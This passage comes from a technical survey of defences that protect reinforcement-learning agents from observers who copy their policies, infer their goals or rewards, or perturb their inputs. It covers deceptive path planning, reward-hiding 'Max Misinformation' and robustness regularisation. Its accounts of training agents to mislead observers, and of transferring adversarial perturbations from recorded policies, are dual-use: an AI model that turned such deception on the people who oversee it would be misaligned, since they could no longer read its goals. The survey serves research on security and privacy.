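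In the pooled recordings, policy 2 makes two-thirds of the visits to A, because it also passes through A when it starts in B. Two-thirds of the recorded moves from A therefore lead to the goal, as do two-thirds of those from B. A copy that goes to the goal with probability two-thirds at each step also takes 1.5 steps on average.

This equality holds in general because a copy that reproduces the pooled action frequencies visits every state as often, on average, as the ensemble does. It therefore earns the same return if all episodes run to their end. Zhan and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps. In their example, the policies keep the agent still in two squares near the goal, so an agent that started there might never finish without the limit. The reported gap probably depends on this limit or on how they estimated the returns.

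The defence also failed when Zhan and colleagues gave the observer's copy a memory, which let it infer from earlier moves which policy was acting. The difference between the ensemble and the copy then became relatively minor. The study did not test observers who train their copy in the environment, as GAIL does.

### Hiding the goal or the reward

Some owners care less about copying than about keeping the agent's goal or reward private. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, train agents to act ambiguously. Their ambiguity model chooses actions that fit several candidate reward functions about equally well. It represents an observer who judges each candidate $r$ by how much return the agent would have sacrificed if $r$ were the true reward:

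$$P(r \mid \text{path}) \propto P(r)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t \big[Q_r(s_t,a_t) - \max_a Q_r(s_t,a)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose a hospital robot could be going to the laboratory or the pharmacy, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. If the robot's moves so far are the best possible for reaching the laboratory but 2 points worse than the best moves for reaching the pharmacy, the observer assigns the laboratory a probability of 88%. A deceptive robot tries to keep the probability near 50% for as long as it can. In tests, people identified a deceptive agent's true reward less reliably than an honest agent's.

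Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model explores the wrong states when the agent must learn without a model of its environment. Their replacement explores with the deceptive policy itself and also works with continuous actions.

These methods can fail if the observer learns from experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees the first part of each trip, guesses the destination, and then learns the true destination and the full route. In its grid-world tests, existing deceptive planners became much less effective as the observer learned.

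DeMP adjusts the agent's policy after every trip. After several trips, it also adjusts the starting point for later changes, so that the agent anticipates how the observer will learn instead of reacting too late. DeMP continued to deceive the learning observer while keeping path lengths competitive. But the agent receives the observer's predictions after every trip, which a real observer who keeps quiet would not provide. The owner would have to train against a simulated observer and hope that the real one learns in a similar way.

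Even recent work often assumes a less capable observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) lets a team of agents change its false goals and style of deception along the way, but it still assumes the observer expects every agent to take an optimal path.

Deception can also be a problem for people nearby, who may need to know where a robot is going. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) studies motion planning for several observers at once, with paths that range from easy to hard to interpret.

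### Why random behaviour can reveal a reward

Making a policy as random as possible is a poor way to hide its reward function. An older defence does this while keeping the expected reward above a chosen minimum. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that an observer who knows the resulting policy exactly can recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds however much reward the owner gives up, unless the policy becomes completely random.

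A randomised policy can still reveal its rewards to an observer. If it chooses among three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Their logarithms are evenly spaced, just as the rewards are, so the observer can infer the order and relative size of the rewards. Randomising also lowers the owner's average reward from 2 to 1.32. In the experiments, ten recorded trajectories were enough for an observer to infer a reward whose best policy was nearly optimal for the true reward.

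Chirra and colleagues propose showing the observer something false instead. Their Max Misinformation algorithm solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min}$$

where the anti-reward $r^-$ is high for behaviour that an optimal policy would avoid. One version uses $-\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward. The agent then visits a mixture of valuable and worthless places, and an ordinary observer infers that it values both. This could help rangers who don't want their patrols to show poachers where the animals are.

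In three environments, the correlations between the true and inferred rewards were 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05 with this version, Max Misinformation, and 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11 with a differentially private algorithm. These differences are small, and the clearer advantage of Max Misinformation is that the owner can set a minimum reward. A second version, with an anti-reward based on how often the agent visits each state, gave higher correlations than the private algorithm in all three environments.

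Unusually for this literature, Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who know that the agent is deceiving them. These observers divide the agent's behaviour into clusters and infer a reward from only one, chosen at random or because the agent visits it most. They did worse than observers who ignored the deception. An observer who knows the exact algorithm could do better by guessing a reward, running Max Misinformation on it, and checking whether the result matches the recordings. The researchers didn't test this attack.

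### Masking the controlled system

In control engineering, the owner may want to hide the plant's response to commands rather than the policy. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* considers adding a random signal to the controller's commands to hamper an attacker who listens before sending false sensor readings. The attacker can read this signal along with the command, so it can't serve as a secret watermark. A poorly chosen signal can also help the attacker, because stronger commands move the plant more and can make its dynamics easier to learn.

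*Privacy and Security in Network Controlled Systems via Dynamic Masking* (2022) describes a plant that transforms its sensor signal before sending it, while the controller still works with the original. The plant and controller must therefore share something that the eavesdropper lacks, as with encryption. The defence is designed for an adversary who misunderstands the system's architecture, so an adversary who knows about the mask would be a harder test.

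The owner can also change the plant itself. *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2021) adds a hidden connection inside the plant while the controller is learning, so that an eavesdropper identifies the wrong dynamics. As a simplified example, if a plant's whole state normally carries over to the next step and the hidden connection removes 30% of it, the eavesdropper would estimate a gain of 0.7 instead of 1. This error helps the owner only if the connection changes before the attack, because otherwise the estimate still matches how the plant behaves. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't reach the part of the plant where the connection is.

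### Making the copy less useful

If the owner can't prevent copying, hardening the victim can at least make perturbations computed on the copy less effective. State-adversarial regularisation, the smoothing that Fan and colleagues tested, usually adds a penalty of the form

$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\big)$$

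For each state, training searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most changes the policy's action probabilities without changing any input by more than $\varepsilon$. The factor $\kappa$ weights the penalty. If the policy pushes right with probability 0.9, a perturbation that lowers this to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.23, while lowering it to 0.85 gives about 0.01.

A penalty during training teaches the policy to respond smoothly, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation to change its action. This should also work against an informed attacker, because it doesn't depend on a secret. Fan and colleagues found it more reliable than adversarial training. The penalty alone gives no guarantee, though, because the search during training may miss the worst perturbation.

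*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) describes policy networks that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. If $L$ is known, this limit guarantees that no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the action when the preferred action's score exceeds every other score by more than $2L\varepsilon$.

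With $L = 1$ and the action values from the randomisation example, a perturbation must be at least 0.1 to make the policy choose the action worth 9.8 instead of 10, and at least 3 to make it choose the action worth 4. If the scores are accurate action values, an attacker limited to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can therefore reduce the policy's return by at most 0.2 per step, or 20 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. This limit applies even to an attacker who has the victim's parameters. But a network with a small $L$ may be unable to react sharply when a small change in the input matters.

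Other ways to smooth a policy are less dependable. In defensive distillation, the owner trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. Schott and colleagues note that policies trained this way can still be attacked effectively, whether or not the attacker has access to gradients. They also describe recurrent policies, which base each action on a sequence of observations, so changing a single frame has less effect. This would not hinder an attacker who perturbs every frame.

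Hardening a policy makes training more demanding and often reduces the policy's performance. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that adversarial training typically needs a lot of computing power, which can make it impractical for operators with limited resources.

### Replacing the policy

Regularly replacing the policy seems a natural defence, because an observer's recordings are then of a policy no longer in use. It should work best against attackers who rely on the quirks of one particular policy, such as an opponent who has prepared a best response to it.

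Replacing the policy is much less promising against attacks that exploit what all good policies for a task have in common. Perturbations often transfer between policies trained independently with the same algorithm. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan and colleagues also used recordings of ordinary safe policies to attack adversarially trained policies for the same tasks. These attacks did more damage than random noise in 40 of 54 conditions. Against three of the nine adversarially trained policies, recordings of the ordinary policies worked better than recordings of the target policy itself at every perturbation size.

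Fan and colleagues didn't test replacing the policy on a schedule, but their results suggest that an attacker could keep using old recordings after the owner installs a new, hardened policy. The owner might do better by also changing the training algorithm or widening the safety margin.

Frequent replacement is also expensive, since the owner must train each new policy and, for a robot, test its safety again. Rotating among a few finished policies would be cheaper, but the observer could record each one and learn to recognise which is acting, as the copy with a memory did in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.
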